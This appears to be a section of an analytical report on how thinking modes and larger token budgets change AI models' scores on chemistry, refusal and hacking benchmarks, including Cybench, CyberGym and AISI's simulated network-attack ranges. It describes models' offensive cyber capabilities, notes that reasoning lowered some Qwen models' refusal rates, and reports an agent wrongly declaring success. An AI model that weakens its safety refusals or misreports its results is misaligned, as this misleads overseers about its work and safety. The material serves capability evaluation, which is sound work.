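Shanghai AI Lab's chemistry tests mostly concern recall and the prediction of toxicity. The scores again run from thinking off to thinking on.

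| Test | Qwen-3-8B | Qwen-3-32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, chemistry | 54.7% → 61.8% | 60.3% → 67.2% | 72.3% → 75.3% |
| ChemBench, toxicity and safety | 31.4% → 38.7% | 38.4% → 44.9% | 47.7% → 45.8% |
| Toxicity of molecules | 55.6% → 57.4% | 55.3% → 55.7% | 61.3% → 60.3% |

Thinking removed 11% to 17% of the errors on WMDP's chemistry questions, and helped more there than on the biology questions. The two Qwen models each gained about 7 points, or roughly two standard errors. QwQ had gained 10 points over Qwen-2.5 on the same questions, so the effect seems to be real for Alibaba's models at least. Calculation is the likely explanation, but the lab doesn't separate the questions that need it. Every model already scored above the human baseline of 43.3%, which again comes from only two experts.

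On ChemBench's toxicity and safety questions, the Qwen models gained a similar amount with reasoning on, and Claude's score fell slightly, well within the noise. Claude scored higher than the Qwen models without reasoning on both chemistry tests and gained less from it. Even without a chain of thought, Claude may have been recalling most of what it had learned in training, while the Qwen models may have needed one to recall some of what they had learned.

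Thinking made almost no difference in predicting whether a molecule is toxic. On that test of 870 questions, the changes ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2. On the biology test about toxic proteins, the three models gained 38, 6 and 14 points, and all ended up between 84% and 87%. Models can probably infer a protein's toxicity from other things they know, as the gains of R1 and QwQ on this test also suggested. A possible reason thinking didn't help with small molecules is that a slight change in structure can change toxicity in ways that nobody can work out from general principles, so longer reasoning is of little use. Qwen-3-8B's low score of 47% on proteins with thinking off could also reflect some quirk in how it answered.

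*ToxReason* (2026) tests more directly whether a model understands why a substance is harmful, which a correct prediction alone doesn't show. The model gets experimental evidence about similar compounds and has to trace how the substance causes organ damage, starting from its first interaction in the body. This kind of test would be better for detecting a benefit from reasoning than one that requires only a prediction.

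### Reading the structure of molecules

In chemistry, reasoning has the largest effects when a model has to work with molecular structure. Chemists often write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES, which uses letters for atoms and symbols for rings and branches. To answer a question about the molecule, the model has to determine from this text which atoms are joined to each other. It does this step by step, and each step depends on earlier ones.

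In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) introduced ChemIQ, a test of 816 short-answer chemistry questions. They ran OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort and used the chat model GPT-4o as a baseline.

| Task | GPT-4o | o3-mini, low | o3-mini, medium | o3-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming drug-like molecules | 0% | 10% | 18% | 29% |
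| Naming simple molecules with six attached groups | 0% | about 33% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Predicting the product of a common reaction | 18% | 36% | 51% | 56% |

The reasoning models scored between 50% and 57% overall at their highest settings, compared with 3% to 7% for the models that didn't reason. This test also requires written answers, so the small gain on BioLP-Bench isn't typical of that format in general. It matters more whether the question contains everything the model needs. A SMILES string fully specifies a molecule's structure, so a model that works carefully enough can find the answer in it, but a laboratory protocol leaves out most of what an experienced scientist would bring to it.

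Runcie and colleagues also compared the effort levels question by question, an analysis the Shanghai results lack. They published the models' outputs so that others can repeat the comparison.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested with reasoning budgets from 128 to 32,768 tokens, hardly improved across the three highest budgets. The model had stopped using the extra tokens, so this result doesn't show that longer reasoning would have been useless. It could also exceed its budget, and used about 12,000 tokens on average when given 8,192. Differences between lower budgets could have a large effect. The model's success rate at identifying small molecules from simulated laboratory spectra ranged from 33% to 94% depending on the budget.

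Formatting can distort results like these. DeepSeek-R1 scored 24% under the original scoring program and 50% once a better program extracted its answers. The 26-point difference is unrelated to the model's chemistry ability, yet it is larger than most of the effects of reasoning in biology.

*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger test, confirms that reasoning effort matters. Its 5,111 questions about 849 molecules require models to count features, identify which atoms form them, or write a molecule that meets a set of conditions. The researchers tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss at medium and high effort.

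| Model and task | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, all tasks | 27.2% | 35.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, all tasks | 26.5% | 47.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, counting | 29.1% | 46.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, locating atoms | 22.3% | 42.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, writing molecules | 28.0% | 53.7% |

The standard errors for the overall scores are below one point, so chance can't explain the gains. The larger model did no better than the smaller one at medium effort but led by 12 points at high effort, a difference that testing only at medium effort would have missed.

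Wrong answers were longer on average than right ones for each of the ten best models. This is consistent with the benefit of high effort, because hard questions produce both longer chains of thought and more wrong answers. But a long chain of thought is not evidence that the model has made progress.

*Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) reports only small differences between Qwen3's scores with thinking on and off. On counting atoms, Qwen3-30B scored 85.5% with thinking off and 80.5% with it on, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-4o scored only 4% on ChemIQ's carbon-counting questions. The two tests differ, but part of the gap between the models may be because Qwen3 tends to reason in its visible answer, and counting atoms only requires writing them out one by one.

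The same study compared two versions of the open model OLMo 3.1, one trained to reason and one trained to follow instructions. The reasoning version was much better at writing molecules, with an average similarity to the target of 0.51, compared with 0.31 for the instruction version. It was worse at recognising two forms of the same compound, scoring 62% compared with 74%. Extra reasoning may interfere with recognition if recognition is a quick judgement, but the two versions also differ in their training.

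The gains on ChemIQ and MolecularIQ matter less for misuse than their size suggests. Bartmann and colleagues point out that free chemistry software solves MolecularIQ's questions exactly. Someone who can use that software gets nothing new from a model that counts rings correctly. The skill matters because a model that misreads a molecule can't be trusted with the harder work that depends on reading it correctly.

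### Planning a synthesis

Planning how to make a compound is the chemical task closest to a real weapons project, and according to the theory it should also benefit most from reasoning. Chemists usually plan backwards, from the target molecule through simpler ones to materials they can buy. Each choice limits the next, and one bad step makes the whole route unusable.

General models have done badly at retrosynthetic planning even with thinking on. *Reinforced Reasoning for End-to-End Retrosynthetic Planning* (2026) tested them on producing a complete route in a single attempt, using thinking modes where the models had them. The best scored 1.9%. Because thinking was already on, the result doesn't show how much it added to the score.

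Models seem to struggle with synthesis planning largely because they have trouble reading the molecules. *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026) split the task into stages. No model solved any problem when it had to go straight from SMILES to a plan in a formal planning language, but most of the strong models planned successfully when they received structured descriptions of the molecules and reactions. MolecularIQ found that more effort helps models read molecules. If reading is the main difficulty, longer reasoning could therefore improve synthesis planning indirectly, and software that reads the structures for the model could have the same effect without any extra reasoning.

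The 1.9% score shouldn't be taken as a limit on current models. *Solvent* (2026) presents a model built specifically for planning multistep syntheses. On 400 target molecules, it was "competitive with frontier LLMs", which suggests that the best general models were not close to zero. Benchmarks in this field differ in what they accept as a valid route. *Solvent* also notes that predicting yields and competing reactions by computer remains an open problem, so a route that passes such a test may still fail in the laboratory.

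Reasoning seems to matter less when a model only has to propose many candidates. *General-purpose LLMs as Constrained Crystal Composition Generators* (2026) had a model suggest 5,000 compositions for one family of crystals. The model found 96% of the stable ones at medium reasoning effort and 88% at low or minimal effort. With that many suggestions, a model can be wrong often and still succeed, so repeated attempts partly substitute for careful reasoning. This was a mild test, because the highest setting was only medium and the model spent just 7% of its tokens on reasoning.

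### Refusals move separately

Thinking also changed how often the models refused harmful requests, and these changes didn't follow the changes in skill. Shanghai AI Lab measured refusals on HarmfulQA, which contains openly dangerous questions, and SOSBench, which describes hazardous situations less directly. The table gives refusal rates with thinking off and then on.

| Refusal test | Qwen-3-8B | Qwen-3-32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
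|---|---|---|---|
| HarmfulQA, biology | 82.8% → 66.0% | 79.1% → 35.7% | 89.9% → 89.9% |
| SOSBench, biology | 22.0% → 19.2% | 31.8% → 19.0% | 67.9% → 95.6% |
| HarmfulQA, chemistry | 6.2% → 4.0% | 13.0% → 3.1% | 23.1% → 29.5% |
| SOSBench, chemistry | 47.6% → 47.9% | 72.2% → 41.8% | 78.4% → 93.9% |

With thinking on, Qwen-3-32B and Claude both became better at troubleshooting. Qwen also refused less on all four tests, and its refusal rate on openly dangerous biology questions fell by more than half. Claude refused more on three of the tests and just as often on the fourth. Whether reasoning appeared to weaken or strengthen safety training therefore depended on which model was tested.

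Thinking may help a model notice what a request is for, which would explain Claude's pattern. With thinking on, its refusal rate for openly dangerous questions, which need little interpretation, stayed the same in biology and rose by 6 points in chemistry. For the indirect requests in SOSBench, it rose by 28 points in biology and by more than 15 in chemistry. The same ability could lead a model to find reasons to help if its developer hasn't trained it to apply its safety rules while it reasons. That could be what happened with Qwen, though the lab didn't test either explanation.

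*SafeRBench* (2025) found that the effect of thinking on safety varied with model size even within the Qwen-3 family. Thinking made the smallest model less safe, mid-sized models safer and more likely to refuse, and the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, less safe. This is hard to reconcile with the Shanghai results if the mid-sized group includes the 8B and 32B models, since both mostly refused less with thinking on in the Shanghai tests. The two studies used different prompts, and *SafeRBench* covers safety in general, while the Shanghai tests concern biology and chemistry. Refusals seem to depend too much on the particular model and questions to support a general statement about how reasoning affects compliance.

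Changes in how often a model refuses can also distort tests of skill. *BenchBench-Protocol*, for example, scores a refusal as zero, the same as a useless answer. With thinking on, a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet could refuse more questions close to real pathogens or toxic chemicals, and its score could then fall even though its competence had risen. Qwen-3-32B could instead score higher partly because it refused less.

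## Hacking tests with reasoning switched on and off

The measured gains from reasoning on hacking tests range from almost nothing to more than tripling the score. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, only one of three models improved by more than two tasks with thinking switched on. On CyberGym, where agents have to reproduce real software flaws, more thinking made a large difference to GPT-5 and a small one to the other models. In theory, hacking exercises should benefit more from reasoning than written tests do, because each command returns new information to reason about. The small gains are partly because agents write out some of their reasoning between commands even with thinking switched off.

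### Three models on Cybench

Shanghai AI Lab also ran Cybench on the three models it had compared in biology and chemistry. Each model had a Linux machine with hacking tools, open internet access and a bare description of the task. It got one run per task, with three chances to submit the flag and a limit of 30 messages (15 commands and their results). The table shows the number of tasks each model solved out of 40.

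| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 2 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 9 |

The lab calls its comparisons "compelling evidence" that reasoning makes models better at these tasks. It cites the two Qwen-3 models and the older pair of Qwen-2.5 and QwQ, but not Claude, which gained least. It also says that reasoning can unlock offensive skills that Qwen-3-8B had not shown before, but two tasks are limited evidence for that claim.

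A better model could make up for the lack of thinking. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking off solved nine tasks, as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. GPT-4o, a chat model, solved seven, as many as Qwen-3-32B with thinking on.

Nearly all the tasks that any model solved were easy ones, which the fastest human team had finished in under 11 minutes. Two exceptions had taken people 42 and 132 minutes. The models mostly failed hard tasks with thinking on or off, so the results provide very little evidence about whether thinking helps with them.

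Across all the models in the study, 83 of the 90 successful runs got the flag right on the first submission. Shanghai AI Lab takes this as a sign that agents can't correct their own mistakes. But counting submissions misses most of the error correction that thinking is supposed to improve. An agent may have corrected several failed commands before submitting anything, and it can usually tell when it has found a flag because flags often have a fixed format.

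### How little one task can prove

Claude's gain of one task is no evidence that thinking helped. If Claude had a 50% chance of solving each of ten Cybench tasks, and always solved or always failed each of the others, a second run in the same mode would beat the first by at least one task about 41% of the time. The result is compatible with a real gain of several tasks or a small loss.

Qwen-3-32B's gain of five tasks is more convincing, but how much more depends on which tasks it solved. If, with thinking on, it solved the same two tasks it had solved with thinking off plus five new ones, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 6% of the time. If it failed those two and solved seven new ones, the probability rises to 18%.

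The three models together succeeded in 10 of 120 runs without thinking and 18 of 120 with it. By the same calculation, a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if thinking preserved all ten of the earlier successes, and about 18% of the time if it preserved none. So thinking probably helped on these tasks, though the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Repeating every task several times in each mode would give a much better estimate.

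### Security knowledge hardly changes

Shanghai AI Lab also gave the models four sets of questions about computer security and running computer systems. The scores below show results with thinking off first, then with thinking on.

| Test | Qwen-3-8B | Qwen-3-32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric | 87.1% → 86.0% | 88.8% → 88.4% | 90.2% → 93.0% |
| SecEval | 68.3% → 63.2% | 73.6% → 74.7% | 75.6% → 76.2% |
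| SecBench | 87.5% → 88.4% | 88.2% → 91.6% | 91.1% → 91.1% |
| OpsEval | 76.5% → 75.6% | 83.1% → 81.8% | 84.1% → 86.1% |

With reasoning on, Qwen-3-8B's average score across the four tests fell by 1.6 points, while Qwen-3-32B's rose by 0.7 and Claude's by 1.4. High starting scores can't fully explain the lack of larger gains, because all three models had plenty of room to improve on SecEval. Qwen-3-8B's SecEval score fell by 5 points. If the lab used all of the test's more than 2,000 questions, that drop is over three standard errors, and reasoning probably hurt the model's performance somewhat.

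These results resemble those for WMDP in biology, where thinking also barely improved scores on multiple-choice questions about facts. The lab's explanation is that capture-the-flag tasks require a model to plan, use tools and adapt to what it finds, which a knowledge test doesn't measure. That seems right but incomplete. A developer who tested only security knowledge might therefore wrongly conclude that thinking makes no difference to hacking.

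### Malware analysis and threat reports

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models interpret evidence, using two sets of questions based on the work of security analysts, who defend networks. The researchers, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, expected reasoning models to do much better than other models, as they do in mathematics and programming. They were surprised to find no such "step-change".

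The malware test has 609 questions. Each comes with a log of what a malicious program did when the researchers ran it in a sealed environment. The threat intelligence test has 588 questions about 45 published reports on attackers and their methods. A question can have several correct options, and the model scores only if it selects all of them and no others. The models scored between 23% and 34% on the malware test, where guessing would yield about 0.6%, and between 43% and 53% on the threat intelligence test, where guessing would yield about 1.7%. The malware scores come from a corrected revision, made after a group at Microsoft reported a bug.

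This scoring rule should make an improvement in reasoning easier to see. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole question right about 35% of the time. With 93% accuracy per option, it would do so about 48% of the time. The lack of a large gap is therefore a little more informative here than on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

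Deason and colleagues suggest that developers have not trained their models to reason about security, and that training on security data and worked examples might produce the missing gain. Wang and colleagues' results on CyberGym, which they built, give a little support to the idea that the subject of the training matters. Three models specially trained for software engineering solved at most 2% of its tasks, but these were small open models, so their size may also have limited their performance.

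Other explanations are also plausible. Many questions in *CyberSOCEval* depend on recognising which technique a piece of evidence points to. If a model doesn't know the technique, it can't run a command to find out, and thinking longer gives it no new information. Models also had trouble reading the evidence. They scored 5 to 10 points higher on the threat reports when they received the text instead of images of the pages, a difference about as large as the gap between the best and worst models.

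The researchers used Meta's Llama models to write the questions, which may also have hidden some of the benefit of reasoning. They warn that this could inflate the Llama models' own scores. Those are chat models, so inflated scores would narrow the gap between chat models and reasoning models. However, human experts checked and edited every question.

The comparison is also much less controlled than turning thinking on and off in the same model. Deason and colleagues compared reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 with different models from several developers, and left every thinking setting at its default. Other differences between those models could hide a real benefit from reasoning.

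### Reproducing real software flaws

An agent trying to trigger a flaw in CyberGym usually has to follow data through many functions and work out what input will reach the faulty code. Reasoning should help with such a long chain of dependent steps. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human experts took about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports.

CyberGym can also detect smaller effects than Cybench because it has far more tasks. The comparisons with thinking on and off use 300 of its 1,507 tasks, so each additional task solved raises the score by a third of a percentage point, compared with 2.5 points on Cybench.

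The benchmark has appeared in two editions, which tested different models. In the 2025 edition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B, a much larger relative of the Qwen models in the Shanghai study, each reproduced 2 to 3 percentage points more of the flaws with thinking switched on. A gain of that size could be luck, because with 300 tasks and scores near 10%, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

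The same edition reports that Claude scored 2 points lower (about six tasks) with thinking on at finding further vulnerabilities, where an agent's input crashes the program even after the repair. Thinking may have kept Claude focused on the described flaw, so that it came across others less often, but the drop is also small enough to be noise.

The later edition, which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, adds GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 scored 7.7% at minimal reasoning effort (23 flaws in 300 tasks) and 22.0% at high effort (66 flaws). The difference is about five standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 improved only slightly with thinking on.

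With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% of the flaws on the full benchmark, the best result of any model in that condition. High effort raised GPT-5's score from less than half of Claude's to slightly above it, although the two models' figures come from different sets of tasks.

These scores are all from 2025 models, so the best result, about 20%, doesn't show what current models can do. The developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have since adopted CyberGym for their system cards. CAISI's later results for GPT-5.5 on other hard hacking tasks were far higher.

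### Agents reason with thinking off

An agent still reasons when its thinking mode is switched off. The agent program that Shanghai AI Lab used on Cybench follows a pattern called ReAct, short for "reason and act". In every round, with thinking on or off, the model assesses what it knows, forms a hypothesis or a smaller goal, and then chooses a command. This reasoning stays in the model's history as text, so the model can build on it in the next round.

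OpenHands, the agent program behind the best CyberGym results, includes a "think" tool that only records what the model writes. In one published run, GPT-4.1, a chat model, had tried several simple inputs without causing a crash. It then used the tool to write what was effectively a chain of thought, covering why the inputs had probably failed, what kind of file the flaw might require and what it would investigate if the next attempt failed too.

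One of the main theoretical reasons to expect a large gain from reasoning is that a model can perform only a limited number of sequential steps when it answers immediately. This reason is weaker for an agent that writes notes over dozens of rounds, because the notes let it exceed that limit even with thinking switched off. Comparing results with thinking on and off therefore measures the benefit of reasoning more in each round, or of having been trained to reason, and both could be much smaller than the benefit of some reasoning over none.

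Agents without a thinking mode can already find new flaws in real software. For the 2025 edition, Wang and colleagues ran OpenHands with GPT-4.1 on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects, without telling the agent what to look for. The agent triggered 16 crashes, which they traced to eight distinct vulnerabilities. So a chat model's low score on known flaws is weak evidence that it is harmless.

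### Why GPT-5 gained more than Claude

GPT-5's low score at minimal effort may be due more to how OpenAI trained that setting than to the difficulty of hacking without reasoning. GPT-5 also gained far more from thinking than Claude Sonnet 4 did on FRAMES, the general-knowledge test that Zhao and colleagues ran, and it often declined to answer with thinking off. If it gives up as readily during a hacking task, high effort may partly be correcting that tendency rather than adding skill.

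Developers offer a direct mode for different reasons. One may want quick, cheap replies to simple requests, and another may want a model that works well as an agent even when it doesn't think at length. A large gain from switching thinking on can mean that the thinking is good or that the direct mode is poor, and readers can't tell which from the difference between the two scores.

The models also had different limits on reasoning. Wang and colleagues gave the Claude models a thinking budget of 2,048 tokens and capped Qwen3-235B's output at 4,096 tokens with thinking on. The much smaller Qwen3-8B wrote more than 4,096 tokens per answer on the GPQA science questions. One step in a hacking task may need less reasoning than an exam question, but the caps could have cut off some useful reasoning. GPT-5 ran at high effort, so its larger gain may come partly from more reasoning.

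The Claude models in this comparison used extended thinking only in response to a user message, not after receiving output from a tool. With the usual tool interface, Claude would therefore have thought at length only at the start of the task. Wang and colleagues avoided this by disabling the interface in both modes.

If Shanghai AI Lab left the interface on, its Cybench result for Claude may understate how much thinking can help, because the model would have had no chance to think at length about what it discovered, which is where reasoning should be most useful.

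### When tools or behaviour are the limit

Reasoning can't help much if a run fails for reasons unrelated to solving the problem. In the later edition of CyberGym, about 30% of GPT-4.1's runs ended early because the agent gave up or wrongly declared success. In almost 20%, it wrote out a very long input character by character when a short piece of code would have generated it. These inputs often exceeded the output limit and caused an error.

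The agent also spent a lot of its effort searching. It searched or listed files about 30 times per run, and roughly a quarter of those commands failed. In one transcript it ran almost the same text search about ten times in a row. A model that reasoned better might have stopped sooner, but Wang and colleagues also recommend better search tools, which would help a model with reasoning on or off.

In Shanghai AI Lab's general tests, thinking affected the skills behind hacking unevenly. It raised Qwen-3-32B's score on LiveCodeBench's programming contests from 64% to 91%, and Claude's from 63% to 87%. Both models should have improved a good deal on Cybench if programming skill had been the main obstacle there, but Claude solved only one more task with thinking on.

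On BigCodeBench, which tests everyday programming with existing software libraries, all three models scored lower with thinking on. Qwen-3-8B, for example, fell from 25% to 16%. On GAIA, the set of practical tasks for AI assistants, Qwen-3-32B fell from 34% to 26% while Claude rose from 56% to 60%. GAIA has only 165 questions, so either change could be due to chance. Still, Qwen-3-32B's improvement on Cybench probably didn't come from handling tools better in general.

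o4-mini scored low on CyberGym partly because nobody was there to reply when it stopped to ask for confirmation. An attacker could tell it to continue, or write an agent that did so automatically, so the score is a poor guide to how much the model's reasoning would help an attacker.

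## Longer runs and larger token budgets in attack simulations

Turning thinking on lets an agent reason more at each step of a hacking task. Testers can also leave that setting unchanged and let the agent run for longer. In simulated attacks, recent models keep solving new tasks after tens of millions of tokens, and the success rate rises by a similar amount each time the token budget doubles. But better models have raised scores at least as much as longer runs have, and most of the evidence comes from networks with nobody defending them.

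### Runs of up to 50 million tokens

AISI and the security company Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tests with much higher limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). Both tested older models as well as models released in November 2025. No model could fit 50 million tokens in its context window, so AISI gave the agents a tool that condensed the record of their earlier work.

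Testers previously had little reason to pay for such long runs, because older models often lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake. In the new tests, the older models gained something from extra budget, but the newer ones gained more and could use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as a typical test allows. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that those tasks were too hard for the models.

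AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to almost $100 on a few of the hardest. These are small sums for an attacker with one target, but evaluators pay far more in total because they need to run many tasks several times each.

AISI cautions that it ran enough attempts to show that larger budgets help, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely. It also can't say exactly how much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the agent program around it.

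### The gain from each doubling

AISI found that success rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget:

success = *a* + *b* · log₂(tokens),

where *b* is the number of percentage points gained each time the budget doubles. As an illustration, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes log₂ 25, or about 4.6, doublings, so *b* is about 5.4 points. The first 5.4 points cost an extra 2 million tokens per attempt, while the last 5.4 cost an extra 25 million.

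A success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the line has to bend at both ends. In AISI's example, a straight line would reach 0% at about 1 million tokens and 100% at about 400 billion. The straight stretch probably reflects the mix of tasks. If the model needs some minimum number of tokens to finish each task, the success rate at a given budget is the share of tasks whose minimum falls within it. If those minimums are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget adds the same share of tasks. The gains stop when the test runs out of longer tasks, or when the model can't do the remaining ones at any budget. The slope therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

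AISI's later paper *More compute, more capability* supports this explanation. It takes the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, and compares its token count with the time a skilled person would need. Longer tasks needed more tokens, following a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. If that exponent applies to human time, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times the tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. That is a much steeper rise and hard to reconcile with the power law, so neither is a safe guide to how many tokens a particular task will need.

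Either way, a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI measures a model's hacking skill by its 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, AISI's estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the same suite takes a human 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Models also appear to be improving faster with the larger budget, where the trend across the past year's models is about 60% steeper than with the smaller one.

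### What a token budget pays for

A token budget covers the chain of thought, the agent's commands, tool output and failed attempts. It normally also counts the history that the model rereads before each step, which can be much larger than everything else. If an agent takes 500 steps and at each one reads 100,000 tokens of history and writes 1,000 new tokens, the run uses 50.5 million tokens. The agent wrote only 500,000 of them, or about 1%, and some of those are commands rather than reasoning.

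A larger budget therefore mostly gives a model more steps rather than a longer chain of thought. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested this kind of scaling for AISI on seven benchmarks. On the five that don't involve hacking, each call to a model allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, however large the total budget. Extra budget gave the models more chances to reason and more results to reason about. It also let them try again after a wrong answer, up to 999 times. On the hacking tasks, the models received feedback on whether they had succeeded.

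The study can't separate the benefit of thinking from the benefits of seeing more results and retrying. That would require testing the same model with thinking on and off at several token budgets.

McFadyen and colleagues found that the benefit of a larger token budget varied widely between subjects. All ten models tested on 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points, though 16 million is already a generous budget.

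McFadyen and colleagues reused data that AISI had already collected, so the hacking results in this study do not independently confirm AISI's earlier ones. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) provides a separate check by calculating what completed runs would have scored under lower spending limits. Success on Cybench rose with the budget, although the size of the effect varied a lot. Spending more doesn't help much if an agent is looking at the wrong evidence, and on a defensive test where agents investigate an attack, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score at a lower cost than some weaker runs.

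### Attacks on a simulated company network

AISI's cyber ranges show how longer runs affect a whole attack rather than a single puzzle. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI first estimated that an expert would need 14 hours for The Last Ones and later raised the estimate to about 20.

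Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This must be a relative gain, because 59% of the range's 32 steps would be 19 extra steps, more than any model could have gained when the best single run reached only step 22. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. A 59% increase would take it to 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI gives in a later report.

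| Model | Token budget | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Its newer version also completed the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. In the earlier study, the most recent models had averaged fewer than two of Cooling Tower's seven steps.

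Open models have since completed The Last Ones too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

### Longer runs compared with better models

The table allows a rough comparison of the gains from larger token budgets and from newer models. With ten times as many tokens, Opus 4.6 got about six steps further. Mythos Preview, which came out two months later, got another six steps further at the same budget. At a fixed 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 got eight steps further than GPT-4o, which came out 18 months earlier. GPT-4o is a chat model, so reasoning training may account for some of those eight steps, but too much else changed over that period to tell how many.

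A longer run can't always make up for a weaker model. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on the range The Last Ones before it reached 100 million tokens. Better models still needed long runs, since AISI found that no model it tested completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models solved harder capture-the-flag tasks, succeeded more consistently on the ones they could solve, and used fewer tokens. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* similarly reports that successful runs by GPT-6 Astra would be substantially cheaper than those by GPT-5.6 Sol if both models cost the same per token. However, AISI says newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

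### A hardened network with no planted route

The attacks on The Last Ones follow a path that its designers built into the network. In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately built attack path. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the totals at 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one more run cut short by an unrelated fault.

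AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The five hours in that headline refer to the fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median for GPT-6.2 Astra as 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429.

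Both the model and the token budget mattered in these runs. If AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a comparable budget, the jump from never succeeding to always succeeding came from the model. But a limit of 50 million tokens, which had seemed very large a year earlier, would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs before they finished.

AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses about unfamiliar defences, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour on earlier ranges. One condition in OpenAI's definition of its Critical cyber level is that a model can carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

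The test was easier than AISI intended because a configuration error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though without login details. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a network like this from the inside, but much weaker evidence about whether they could have got in from outside.

### One long run or many short ones

An attacker can use 50 million tokens on one long run or on 25 runs of 2 million each. AISI's illustrative success rate for a run of 2 million tokens is 5%. If the short runs are independent, the chance that at least one of the 25 succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^25, or 72%, compared with 30% for the single long run.

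That calculation assumes the model has a 5% chance on every task. The average could also be 5% because the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others. In that case, 25 short runs would still solve only 5% of the tasks, and the long run would solve six times as many. The Last Ones is an extreme example, since no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. Splitting 100 million tokens into ten runs of 10 million would probably produce no completions. Once a run is long enough to have a real chance, repeating it helps a lot. If the first version of Mythos Preview really succeeds 30% of the time, three independent runs would give about a 66% chance of at least one success.

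McFadyen and colleagues compared the two strategies on the five benchmarks that don't involve hacking. The table shows the share of tasks solved when they gave the whole budget to one run and when they split it between ten. A task counts as solved if any of the ten runs succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
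| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
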